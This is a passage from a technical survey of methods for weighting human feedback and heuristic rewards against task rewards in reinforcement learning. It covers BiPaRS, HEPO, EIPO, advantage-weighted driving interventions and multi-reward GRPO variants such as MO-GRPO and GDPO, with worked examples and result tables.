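Hu and colleagues first tested BiPaRS on two versions of CartPole. The agent could choose any amount of force in one version (continuous actions) and chose from a fixed set in the other (discrete actions). It received −1 if the pole fell and nothing otherwise, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. They used a hand-written rule in place of human feedback. All weights started at 1, and they trained each method 20 times, for 1.2 million steps each time.

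The helpful rule gave +0.1 for a push that reduced the pole's tilt, and the harmful rule gave −0.1 for the same push. A third test used random numbers between −1 and 1 as feedback. The table shows approximately how many steps the agent kept the pole up.

| Feedback | Continuous actions | Discrete actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 170 |
| Helpful | Slightly better than no feedback | Almost 200 |
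| Harmful | 180 with either meta-gradient method, 130 with explicit mapping | Above 170 with either meta-gradient method |
| Random | 170 with explicit mapping, the best method | 150 with all three methods |

With helpful feedback and continuous actions, the ordinary meta-gradient raised the average weight from 1 to 1.5, and the incremental one raised it to 1.8. Naive shaping also worked well with the helpful rule. With the harmful rule, it performed poorly throughout training, as did dynamic potential-based advice, which converts any feedback into a changing potential. Its inventors claimed that it left the best policy unchanged, but Bahrpeyma reports that later researchers disproved this.

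With random feedback, BiPaRS agents did better than agents using the other shaping methods but worse than agents that received no feedback. The random rewards could be as large as 1, ten times the size of the helpful and harmful ones, and similar actions could earn opposite rewards. A network that assigns a weight to each state and action would have to learn to cancel all of these rewards, whereas a designer could remove the feedback component.

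In another test, Hu and colleagues kept the weight functions that BiPaRS had learned from the harmful rule and trained new agents with them. These agents learned much faster than those in the original test and ended up performing better than agents without feedback. This suggests that the learned weights were right and that much of the earlier difficulty came from learning them at the same time as the policy.

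### Negative weights

BiPaRS handled the harmful rule by learning negative weights, which reverse the feedback. A weight of −1 turns the penalty of 0.1 for steadying the pole into a reward of 0.1, which is the helpful rule. Policy shaping similarly treats approval from a trainer with a C below 0.5 as evidence against an action, but the designer has to know or estimate C, whereas BiPaRS learns the reversal from task returns.

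CartPole is ideal for reversing misleading feedback because the agent has only two actions, so ruling out one leaves the other. If an agent has ten actions, reversing a trainer's praise for a bad one rules out that action but doesn't show which of the other nine to take. Reversing random feedback doesn't make it more useful.

Noise in the meta-gradient can also push a weight below zero when the component's true effect is small, and the agent will then avoid what the trainer recommended. A designer who considers this unacceptable can set a minimum weight of zero, so that the method can ignore a component but never reverse it. A persistently negative weight is a reason to talk to the trainer, who may have misunderstood the task or confused the two buttons.

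Large weights, positive or negative, can make feedback look more useful than it is. In the two-action example, the slope for the policy is p(1 − p)(1 − w), so a weight of −1 only doubles the size of each policy step. An agent with no feedback and twice the learning rate would learn just as fast. A comparison between agents with and without feedback therefore needs the separately tuned learning rate that Du and colleagues recommend.

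### One weight or many

The helpful rule was right everywhere and the harmful rule was wrong everywhere, so a single number would have been enough to correct either. Hu and colleagues tested this by replacing the weight function with one learned weight in the continuous-action version. The single-weight method learned better and faster than every other method with both rules, probably because all the agent's experience helps to estimate one number instead of a network's many parameters.

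Hu and colleagues then made half the feedback harmful. A push that reduced the tilt earned 0.1 if the pole was leaning right but lost 0.1 if it was leaning left. A positive weight applied in every state teaches the agent the wrong response when the pole leans left, a negative weight teaches it the wrong response when the pole leans right, and a weight of zero discards the helpful feedback along with the harmful. The three BiPaRS methods did best in this test. The weights from explicit mapping, plotted for 100 states, varied considerably with the cart's position and the pole's angle.

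It therefore makes sense to start with one weight per component and add detail only if there is evidence that the feedback's quality varies. A designer who has checked a sample of labels may already know where a trainer is unreliable. Two weights, one for each side, would have been enough in the half-harmful test.

### A penalty on joint torque

Hu and colleagues also tested BiPaRS on five simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark: Swimmer, Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The task reward was the benchmark's own. The extra component was

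F = k × (0.25 − average torque)

where the average is over the sizes of the torques at the robot's joints, and k puts F on the same scale as the task reward. An average torque of 0.5 costs 0.25k per step, while a robot that applies no torque earns 0.25k per step. This discourages forceful movements that a fast robot may need.

Each method had ten runs of 3.2 million steps, or 4.8 million for Walker2d. On Hopper, the two meta-gradient methods earned far more task reward than the others. Explicit mapping came next, ahead of naive shaping, dynamic potential-based advice and a method that treats the torque limit as a constraint. The meta-gradient agents on Hopper first reduced their torque, as the penalty encouraged, then increased it as the weights changed. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, BiPaRS only slowed the decline in torque.

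Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these scores may not be the best available, because the penalty makes the policy harder to optimise. The comparison also favours BiPaRS over the constrained method, which is meant to keep torque low even if the robot gets less reward. The penalty came from safety research, and BiPaRS learned to override it because the outer objective contained only the task reward.

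The same would happen to any feedback about something the task reward leaves out, such as a passenger's discomfort. Human judgements of whole episodes can stand in for a missing task reward, but an outer loop would need a great many of them because it has to compare policies repeatedly.

### Delay

A learned weight lags behind the feedback because it can respond only after the policy changes and the agent collects new task rewards. The ordinary meta-gradient also accounts for only the next policy update. In the earlier game where an agent must carry a key to a door, approval for picking up the key brings no immediate gain in task reward. Until the agent opens the door, the task gradient is zero, so the meta-gradient is zero too. The weights stay at their initial values, and the agent is in effect using naive shaping. CartPole avoids this problem because the pole falls in most early episodes,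 which gives the agent a task signal from the beginning.

Weights can also respond too slowly after the agent has learned from bad feedback. Suppose that, in the two-action example, training has reduced the probability of the first action to 1 in 1,000. The meta-gradient is then about −0.000001, and the first weight step is 0.000004 instead of 0.25. The agent almost never takes the action that would show the feedback to be wrong, so the weight needs thousands of updates to fall as far. A low initial weight and continued exploration reduce this risk.

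The meaning of a live trainer's feedback can change while the weight is still adjusting. Bahrpeyma cites research by MacGlashan and colleagues that found trainers tend to reward improvement relative to the agent's current ability. A trainer might praise a robot's first clumsy step but not its hundredth, so a weight learned from the early feedback may be wrong once the praise stops.

### Instability

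The policy and the weights affect each other's updates, so a large change in one can disrupt the other. If the weight's step size in the example were 40 instead of 4, the first update would take the weight from 1 to −1.5. Meta-gradients are also noisy in practice, because they are products of two estimates. If each estimate independently has the wrong sign 30 per cent of the time, their product has the wrong sign 42 per cent of the time. A small step size lets these errors average out but lengthens the delay.

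Using separate data for the two updates also helps. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a method for learning from a fixed dataset, uses one batch to update the policy and another to score the result. With a single batch, the same lucky reward could make both an action and the resulting policy update look good. BiPaRS collects new experience with the updated policy, so each round involves two batches. It also keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the mixture, and the estimates for the mixture become out of date whenever the weights change.

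Many training programs rescale the combined reward by dividing it by its standard deviation, which can interfere with learned weights. Suppose the task reward and the feedback vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling multiplies the task reward by 0.71 when the feedback's weight is 1 and by 0.32 when it is 3, so raising the weight from 1 to 3 cuts the task reward by more than half. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the two parts separately and, where appropriate, rescaling them separately.

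Bahrpeyma found no general rule for how fast a reward should change during training. Designers choose update rates and stopping points by trial and error. This adds to the effort the method requires and makes it easy to tune a new method more than the methods it is compared with.

### Newer two-level methods

Later methods use the outer loop to adjust more than weights. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Gupta and colleagues (2023) that learns the whole reward function from the designer's rules and the task reward. In a 2024 method by Ma and colleagues, a second agent supplies the extra reward and learns from how well the first agent does at the task. *AMFT* (2025) uses a one-step meta-gradient to balance imitation and exploration in language models.

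Many two-level methods require heavy computation because they either need second derivatives or solve the inner problem almost completely before each outer update. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty to the outer objective when the policy falls short of the best possible training return. With this penalty, the algorithm needs only first derivatives and can update the policy and the reward in a single loop, with the reward changing more slowly.

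They also give the agent a bonus for acting randomly, so that the inner problem has only one best policy, and gradually reduce the bonus to zero. They prove that the method reaches a reward that small changes can't improve, though it may not be the best reward overall. The number of samples in their guarantee grows as 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the target for the squared size of the outer gradient, so halving ε multiplies the number by 1,024. With a fixed bonus the factor is only 8, but the method then solves a slightly different problem. The proof covers tasks with a finite number of states and actions. The experiments, on a grid world and a small language model that learned to write happy tweets, did not test whether the method can detect bad human feedback.

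Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid differentiating through the policy update altogether. After some initial training on the ordinary reward, their method, GERS, repeats four steps:

1. It draws several candidate settings for the parameters of a training reward from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. It trains a copy of the current policy on each candidate.
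3. It scores each copy by its unmodified task return in a separate set of environments.
4. It moves the distribution towards the candidates with the best scores and starts the next round from the best copy.

The outer loop needs only a score for each candidate, so it can work even when the designer cannot see how the agent behaved in the test environments, for example because a client keeps that data private. It also evaluates a reward after many policy updates instead of one, so it captures longer-term effects than a meta-gradient does. On simulated robots, GERS outperformed ordinary training in environments the agent had not seen, and did about as well as training on all the environments at once, which requires full access to them.

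This method requires repeated training. With 10 candidates in each of 20 rounds, the designer needs 200 short training runs, although runs in the same round can happen in parallel. Picking the highest score also favours candidates that got lucky. If 10 candidates are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner will appear about 7.7 points better than average. Scoring the winner again in new runs would give a fairer estimate.

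### Choosing a method

Two-level methods check feedback against the task reward, but they do not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Bahrpeyma's count of methods that add a changing reward to the task reward has 21 entries. None of them both selects the added reward by measured performance and exactly preserves the best policy, though Bahrpeyma does not claim that doing both is impossible.

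One way to attempt it is to learn the weight on a potential. As with any potential that changes during training, the agent must lose on leaving a state what it gained on arrival, so the program has to store the weight along with the potential:

F = γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s)

where w is the weight that applied when the agent arrived in s, and w′ is the weight on its arrival in s′.

A one-step meta-gradient still could not learn this weight, because the policy gradient of a potential-based reward is zero on average. An outer loop that measures performance after many updates, as GERS does, could detect whether the potential speeds up learning.

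Bahrpeyma offers a guide to choosing a method. If more than one row applies, the higher one takes priority.

| Situation | Suggested starting point |
|---|---|
| Several agents share one reward | Potentials combined with an estimate of each agent's contribution |
| A reliable formal description of the task exists | Potentials based on that description |
| Preserving the objective is critical for safety | Potentials from the agent's value estimates, or exploration bonuses corrected to preserve the best policy |
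| People can only compare or rank attempts | A reward model learned from preferences |
| A live trainer is available and affordable | Feedback treated as advice on actions, or as a judgement relative to the agent's current ability |
| Computing power is plentiful and the reward is hard to design | Two-level methods, or rewards written by a language model |
| None of these | The same potentials or corrected bonuses as for safety |

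The guide places two-level methods low on the list, mainly because they require a lot of computation. They require much less when the designer has only a few components and learns one weight for each. The approach suits tasks where the task reward is trustworthy, the agent already earns it fairly often, and the quality of the feedback is unknown.

To show that learning the weights is worthwhile, Bahrpeyma recommends comparing the full method with three alternatives: training with no extra reward, the best fixed potential, and the same method with adaptation switched off. All should get similar amounts of tuning, and at least one test should use deliberately misleading feedback. For learned weights, the third comparison could involve training a new policy with the final weights held constant, as Hu and colleagues did with the harmful rule. If the constant weights work as well or better, the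 designer can keep them and skip the outer loop in later runs of the same task.

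## Limiting human rewards by comparison with a reference policy

Two-level methods have to estimate how a small change in a weight will affect the task reward, which is difficult because the change acts through training. A simpler method is to compare the main policy with a *reference policy*, which the program trains on only one kind of reward. The main policy must earn at least as much task reward as the reference policy. If it earns less, the program lowers the weight on the human reward. Lee and colleagues built this check into HEPO (heuristic-enhanced policy optimisation). They were testing HEPO when they compared robots trained on the task reward, on hand-written rules and on a mixture of both.

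### The constraint and its multiplier

HEPO trains two policies at once. The reference policy learns from the human-written reward alone, and the main policy learns from both rewards. Let T be the main policy's expected task return, H its expected return on the human reward, and T_ref the reference policy's expected task return. The goal is to

maximise T + H, subject to T ≥ T_ref

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to turn it into a price. A *Lagrange multiplier* α, which cannot be negative, multiplies the gap between the two policies:

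T + H + α(T − T_ref)

The program adjusts the main policy to make this expression larger and adjusts α to make it smaller. If the main policy is behind the reference policy, T − T_ref is negative, so α rises, which increases the penalty for the shortfall. If the main policy is ahead, α falls until it reaches zero.

T_ref doesn't depend on the main policy, so for any given α the main policy simply maximises (1 + α)T + H. Its reward at each step is

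(1 + α)R + F

where R is the task reward and F is the human reward. The multiplier appears only in front of the task reward, but it also controls the relative weight of the human reward. Dividing a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are best, so the main policy has the same goal as an agent that trains on

R + F/(1 + α)

The human reward's weight is therefore w = 1/(1 + α), which is 1 when α is 0, 0.5 when α is 1 and 0.1 when α is 9. The weight can approach zero, but it is always positive and never exceeds 1, so HEPO can only reduce the influence of a misleading rule, whereas BiPaRS could reverse it.

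HEPO also applies a single multiplier to the whole human reward. If that reward contains five good terms and one bad one, HEPO cannot reduce the bad term's influence without reducing that of the other five by the same proportion.

### Estimating which policy is ahead

The slope of the expression with respect to α is T − T_ref, so the program has to estimate this gap at every update, which it does using *advantages*. An action's advantage over a policy is how much more task return the agent can expect from taking that action and then following the policy than from following the policy from the start.

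When the discounted advantages along an episode are summed, the intermediate value estimates cancel, as potentials do in potential-based shaping. This leaves the episode's task return minus the policy's expected return from the same starting state. Measuring the main policy's actions against the reference policy therefore gives an estimate of T − T_ref.

Lee and colleagues make the comparison in both directions so that they can use every episode. If A₁ is the average advantage of the main policy's actions over the reference policy, and A₂ is the average advantage of the reference policy's actions over the main policy, the update is

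α ← α − (η/2)(A₁ − A₂)

where η is the step size. Suppose η is 0.1, A₁ is −0.4 and A₂ is 0.2. Both estimates put the main policy behind. The change in α is −0.05 × (−0.4 − 0.2), or +0.03. If α was 1, it becomes 1.03, and the human reward's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.493.

In practice the estimates can be extremely large, so Lee and colleagues take the median of the last eight and pass it to Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by the size of recent gradients. With their step size of 0.01, α moves by roughly 0.01 per iteration while the estimates keep the same sign. If α starts at 0, halving the human reward's weight would take about 100 iterations, and cutting it to a tenth would take about 900. If a designer made the human reward 100 times too large, HEPO would need nearly 10,000 iterations to correct the scale, so it still makes sense to put the two rewards on similar scales before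 training.

### Shared experience

In each iteration, each policy collects half of the episodes and both learn from all of them, so HEPO needs no more experience than ordinary training. However, it must store and update two policies. Lee and colleagues expect the extra memory to be an obstacle to using HEPO with large language models.

The program lets one policy learn from the other's actions by multiplying each action's contribution by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of choosing it. If the reference policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the main policy would have chosen it with probability 0.01, the action counts for a fiftieth as much in the main policy's update. The main policy therefore learns little from behaviour very unlike its own.

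When the reference policy is ahead, HEPO lowers the human reward's weight, even though the human reward alone is producing better results than the mixture. This probably works because the two policies share their episodes. If the reference policy succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts, the main policy has many successful episodes to learn from, however rarely it succeeds itself. A larger task weight then pushes it towards the actions that led to those successes. An agent learning only from its own episodes would gain nothing from this if it rarely earned any task reward. As long as the human reward is good enough to produce the first successes, sharing also helps with the delay that affects meta-gradients, which are zero until the agent first earns some task reward.

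Lee and colleagues tested a version in which only one policy at a time collected episodes. Its performance dropped midway through training, and it never caught up with the version that used both. They suspect a batch from one policy differed too much from what the other policy would have done.

### Results on 29 robot tasks

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated tasks, including walking, flying a helicopter and handling objects with two robotic hands. The benchmarks supplied carefully engineered human rewards. For walking and flying, the task reward measured progress. For most tasks involving objects, it was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. They trained every method with five seeds per task and rescaled the task returns so that a random policy scored 0 and the policy trained on the human reward alone scored 1.

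| Training | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Human reward only | 0.98 |
| Sum of both, human reward at a weight of 1 | 0.84 |
| HuRL, which changes the human reward's weight on a schedule | 0.70 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.02 |
| EIPO, an earlier reference-policy method | 0.27 |
| HEPO | 1.13 |

HEPO had a 62 per cent probability of improving on the human-reward policy. The confidence interval lay entirely above 50 per cent, so the advantage is probably real, but a single HEPO run would still do worse than a single human-reward run fairly often. HEPO enforces its constraint only through a weight that adjusts slowly, so the constraint is not guaranteed to hold. Lee and colleagues also have no proof that HEPO converges to the best policy.

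The simple sum did slightly worse than the human reward alone. Lee and colleagues chose a weight of 1 for the sum after trying several values on three of the tasks, where its performance depended heavily on the weight. HEPO worked well across a wide range of starting weights on the same three tasks. Tuning the sum's weight separately for each of the 29 tasks might narrow the gap with HEPO, but HEPO is meant to avoid that work.

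Lee and colleagues tested potential-based shaping using the human reward itself as the potential, which may be a poor estimate of a state's value. They conclude from the low score that the method's guarantee of preserving the best policy rarely holds in practice, but a bad potential could produce the same score by slowing learning.

### Rewards written by students

Benchmark rewards are tuned over a long time. To test HEPO on less carefully designed rewards, Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students, with varying experience in machine learning and robotics, to write rewards for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. The students had a short time to write a reward, train a policy, watch videos of the result and revise the reward. One group revised their rewards using HEPO and the other using PPO, the ordinary training algorithm HEPO is built on, so that the rewards as a whole would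 not favor one method. Lee and colleagues then used both HEPO and PPO to train new policies on each student's final reward.

Here a score of 1 is the performance of a policy trained on the benchmark's own human reward.

| Student reward | Human reward only | HEPO |
|---|---|---|
| H1, H3, H7, H8, H11 | 1.49 to 1.62 | 2.09 to 2.16 |
| H2 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| H4 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| H5 | 0.30 | 1.68 |
| H6 | 0.66 | 2.01 |
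| H9, H10, H12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

HEPO did better with 9 of the 12 rewards, although it still failed almost completely with H4. Lee and colleagues report an interquartile mean of 0.94 for HEPO and 0.44 for the human reward alone. The averages in the table would give about 1.5 and 0.7, so Lee and colleagues may have used the runs differently in their summary. HEPO roughly doubled the score in both cases.

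The most encouraging cases are H2, H5 and H6, which contained much the same terms as the benchmark's reward but in different proportions. In H5, for example, the penalty on the robot's actions had a weight of 1 instead of 7.5. Ordinary training on these rewards did worse than training on the benchmark's reward, while HEPO roughly matched the benchmark with H2 and easily beat it with the other two. HEPO probably did better because the human reward brought the arm close enough to the cabinet for the task reward to guide learning from there. It could not have corrected the proportions, because it multiplies all the terms by the same number.

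The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the constraint, because HEPO also received the task reward, which the human-reward policy did not. Access to the task reward was not enough by itself, since HuRL and potential-based shaping also had it and both had an interquartile mean of zero. But the published comparison for the students' rewards does not include a simple sum of the two rewards, which would have shown what the multiplier added.

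HEPO's performance still depended on the quality of the students' rewards. Across the twelve rewards, its score had a correlation of 0.9 with the score of the human-reward policy. All twelve rewards were for one task, and the students could see how their rewards performed before submitting them, whereas a trainer giving live approvals cannot see their effect beforehand.

### A reference policy trained on the task reward

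HEPO developed from an earlier method, EIPO (extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation). *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduced EIPO for curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Although these bonuses come from a program rather than a person, they raise the same problem of how much weight to give them. They help in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, but distract the agent in games where points are easy to find.

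EIPO's reference policy learns from the task reward alone. Ideally, the main policy would have to earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. Nobody knows that amount in advance, so EIPO uses the reference policy's task reward instead. The multiplier α works as in HEPO, with a per-step reward of (1 + α)R + F.

The program trains the policies in alternating stages. In one stage, the reference policy collects the episodes and the program updates the main policy. In the other, the main policy collects the episodes and the program updates the reference policy, which can then learn from what the main policy has discovered. The program switches when the current stage stops making progress, and changes α only when the main policy's stage ends.

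Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with at least five seeds each. Adding the bonus at a fixed weight beat training without it 49 per cent of the time, so the bonus didn't help on average. EIPO beat training without the bonus 65 per cent of the time. They also tested a method that kept the two policies similar but had no constraint, and it did no better than a fixed weight with rescaled task rewards. This suggests the constraint accounts for much of EIPO's improvement.

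EIPO adjusted α differently in different games. In a small navigation game, the goal was at the top of the map, and objects that changed position in a corridor at the bottom kept attracting the curious agent. For about the first 500,000 steps α fell, which gave the bonus more weight. It levelled off as the agent found the goal, then rose after about 1 million steps as the agent concentrated on collecting the reward. In most Atari games α also rose over time, which reduced the bonus's weight much as Knox and Stone's method does. In some games it fell. In Carnival, a late fall in α accompanied a jump in the score, when a decaying schedule would have been removing the bonus. EIPO beat a decaying schedule 59 per cent of the time.

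Chen and colleagues suggest that EIPO could also balance other kinds of shaping reward, but their results give some reason for caution. The gains were less consistent when they used a different curiosity bonus with the same initial α and step size, and EIPO's interquartile mean on the 29 robot tasks was only 0.27.

Lee and colleagues blame EIPO's reference policy. On complex robot tasks, an agent trained on the task reward alone often learns very little, so matching it is easy. When they gave HEPO a task-only reference policy on three tasks, the main policy improved on that reference but sometimes did worse than a policy trained on the human reward alone. An easy constraint can't fully explain EIPO's results, because α would then have stayed low and the agent would have behaved like one trained on the simple sum, which scored 0.84. The alternating stages may also have hurt performance by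 making the main policy learn from episodes in which a weak reference policy earned almost nothing.

The choice of reference policy determines which mistakes the constraint can catch. In these two invented cases, the percentages are success rates:

| | Good human reward | Bad human reward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the human reward alone | 80% | 0% |
| Policy trained on the task reward alone | 10% | 40% |
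| Main policy | 50% | 5% |
| HEPO | Raises α, since 50 is below 80 | Lowers α or leaves it at zero, since 5 is above 0 |
| EIPO | Lowers α or leaves it at zero, since 50 is above 10 | Raises α, since 5 is below 40 |

With the good human reward, HEPO keeps training the main policy to improve, while a mediocre result is enough for EIPO. With the bad human reward, only EIPO's constraint reduces the reward's influence. HEPO leaves the reward at or near full weight, although it lowers the agent's score by up to 35 points.

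### When the human reward fails completely

This weakness is most serious when the reference policy never succeeds. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, its task return is zero, and every other policy does at least as well. If the main policy also fails every time, the gap is zero and α does not change. Lee and colleagues start α at 0, so the human reward keeps its full weight of 1 and HEPO becomes naive shaping.

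The four-position example, where each move loses 1 point and the bonus for a forward move is 3, shows how this can happen even when the task reward is informative. Suppose an attempt is cut off after 1,000 moves. A reference policy trained on the bonus alone goes back and forth for all 1,000, for a task return of −1,000. At a weight of 1, the main policy also does best by going back and forth, because this earns 500 points on the combined reward and walking straight to the goal earns only 106. Its task return is also −1,000, which meets the constraint exactly, so α stays at 0.

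If the multiplier α rose above 0.5, the bonus's weight would fall below two thirds and the agent would go to the goal. A task-only reference policy earns 97, which is 1,097 points more than the main policy earns, so α would rise until the agent's behaviour changed.

The students' rewards H9 and H12 test this. In both, the distance term had the wrong sign, so the robot earned reward for moving away from the cabinet. The human-reward policy failed, as expected, and HEPO failed too, both scoring zero. The result was the same for H10, but Lee and colleagues don't say what was wrong with that reward.

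These scores fit the prediction but don't prove that the constraint was responsible. Opening a cabinet may be too hard to learn from an occasional reward for success, in which case the robot would have failed even if the bad reward had a weight of zero. A record of α during these runs would help distinguish the two explanations. If α stayed near zero, HEPO never reduced the bad reward's influence. If α rose and the robot still failed, the task reward was probably too sparse.

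In the abstract of their 2024 conference version, Lee and colleagues claimed that HEPO consistently beats the human-reward policy "regardless of the heuristic rewards' quality", but three ties at zero contradict this. In the 2025 abstract, they made the more careful claim that HEPO performs well with rewards designed by non-experts. HEPO is better suited to a human reward that is partly right, because the reference policy then performs well enough to set a useful standard.

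A designer can check this by measuring the reference policy's success rate during training. If it stays near zero, meeting the constraint is not evidence about the human reward, and the designer should inspect that reward or train without it. The designer could also require the main policy to match the better of two reference policies, one trained on each kind of reward. That would fix the problem in the bad-reward case but would require a third policy.

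The standard can also drop during training. A reference policy may first learn something useful from the human reward and later learn to exploit it, like the bicycle agent that circled its starting point. The reference policy's task return then falls, which makes the constraint easier to meet just as the human reward becomes more dangerous. Comparing the main policy with the best saved version of the reference policy would keep the standard from dropping.

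### Weighting single interventions by their advantage

HEPO adjusts one weight over hundreds of iterations, so it is too slow and too general to judge a single correction from a person. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, compare individual actions instead. In their experiments, 40 people watched an agent learn to drive in a simulator and could take over the steering wheel whenever they thought it necessary. When they did, their action completely replaced the agent's.

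The program stores each intervention and uses it in two ways. It updates the agent's value estimates from what happened after the person's action. It also pulls the policy towards that action by adding a penalty to the policy's loss:

ω × (person's action − agent's action)²

Earlier methods used a fixed ω that the designer chose by hand. Wu and colleagues calculate it from the agent's own value estimates:

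ω = λᵏ × (max[e^D, 1] − 1)

Here D is the estimated value of the person's intervention minus that of the action the agent would have taken in the same state, k is the episode number and λ is slightly below 1. If D is zero or negative, ω is zero and the policy doesn't imitate the person. Ignoring the λ factor, a D of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.65, and a D of 2 gives 6.4.

Wu and colleagues report that guidance sped up training and improved its results without requiring particular expertise from the participants. The rule should achieve this if the value estimates are good, because it filters out a clumsy driver's mistakes and keeps the same driver's useful corrections, which a single reliability figure for each driver could not do.

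Errors in the value estimates distort the weight even when they average out to zero. Suppose an intervention is exactly as good as the agent's own action, so D should be 0 and the intervention should not affect the policy. If the estimate of D is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, ω is 1.72 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.86. If the errors are 2 points either way, the average is 3.2. Noisier value estimates therefore give human interventions more weight on average, because the rule discards underestimates while the exponential magnifies overestimates.

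The scale of the task reward matters for the same reason. Doubling every reward doubles D without changing which actions are best. An intervention with an advantage of 2 would then have an advantage of 4, and its weight would rise from 6.4 to 53.6.

Value estimates can also be consistently too high or too low, particularly in situations the agent has rarely met. If a driver swerves to avoid a hazard that the agent has never hit, the agent's estimates may reflect only the penalty for leaving the lane. D is then negative, and the policy does not learn from a correction that was right. Overestimates can make a bad swerve look excellent. Wu and colleagues' learning algorithm keeps two value networks and uses the lower of their two estimates to calculate learning targets, which reduces overestimation, but the formula for ω uses only one of the networks.

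The program can recover from some of these errors. The person's action still takes effect when ω is zero, so the agent observes the result and can correct its estimates. If the program later reuses the stored intervention, the same action can receive a higher weight. But the λᵏ factor keeps shrinking, and with a λ of 0.99, an intervention in episode 500 counts for less than 1 per cent of what it would have counted for at the start, however valuable it is. If the agent first meets a hazard late in training, it can hardly learn from the driver's response.

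Interventions also make it harder to assign credit for a result. If an agent drifts towards the kerb, the driver steers back and the car reaches its destination, a method that scores the whole trip would reward the drift as well as the correction. Wu and colleagues partly avoid this because their value updates assume that the agent, not the driver, will choose the next action. Methods that score whole attempts can instead split each recording wherever control changed hands, so that the agent's mistake isn't rewarded for the driver's correction.

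## Weighting several rewards when training language models

Developers who train language models often combine several kinds of feedback in one reward. A reward model fitted to people's preferences might score each answer as a whole, while another language model grades it on written criteria, such as accuracy or brevity. Programs can check whether a calculation is right, code passes its tests and the answer has the required format. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Developers usually add these scores together with fixed weights, as in naive shaping.

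The effect of a reward's weight depends on how the training algorithm uses the total reward. Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the kind of algorithm that Rad and colleagues analysed, which standardises the total rewards within each group of answers to the same question. An answer's standardised reward is called its advantage. A component that gives every answer in the group 10 points therefore has no influence, whatever its weight, while one whose scores vary widely can largely determine the advantages.

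### Equal weights and unequal spread

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between one reward and the advantage:

correlation = (σᵢ² + X) / (σᵢσ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward, X is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards, and σ is the standard deviation of the total.

Suppose two unrelated rewards both have a weight of 1 and an average score of 1, but their standard deviations are 1 and 5. Their total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98. The first reward accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the advantage, and would need a weight of 5 to match the second's influence.

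This gets worse when the rewards conflict. If their correlation is −0.5, the narrower reward's correlation with the advantage is −0.33. Training would then tend to lower that reward, even though its weight is positive.

Ichihara and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained small language models to translate English into Japanese. The reward was an automatic accuracy score plus a formula-based readability score. One model's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and in one example it replied in simple English instead of Japanese. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, preferred the trained model to the original in only 35.6 per cent of comparisons.

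### Standardising each reward separately

MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. If K rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage (0.71 for two rewards). With this change, the same translation model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy, and the judge preferred it to the original 68.8 per cent of the time.

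*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes almost the same method for a different reason. Suppose a model writes two answers and a program applies two pass-or-fail checks. If one answer fails both checks and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer passes both checks instead, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Standardising the checks separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. In a tool-use task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, over five training runs each.

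Standardising also magnifies trivial differences. Scores of 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99 become −1, −1, 1 and 1, exactly as scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 would. If a judge's known error rates are constant, standardising undoes the correction for them, because that correction only shifts and rescales the scores.

### When changing a weight has little effect

Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how many answers were too long, and a clear effect appeared only at 0.25. They attribute this to short answers being much easier to write than correct ones.

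The way GRPO normalizes rewards may be part of the explanation. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the length reward varies. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels that reward's weight, so a weight of 0.25 has the same effect as a weight of 1.

Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows results on AIME, a set of competition problems.

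| Training | Correct | Too long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

A designer could treat human approval the same way and count it only when an answer passes an automatic check. The model then could not gain approval by giving up correctness. But if the check wrongly rejected a good answer, the person's approval of it would not count either.

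### Raising the weight of what the model has not learned

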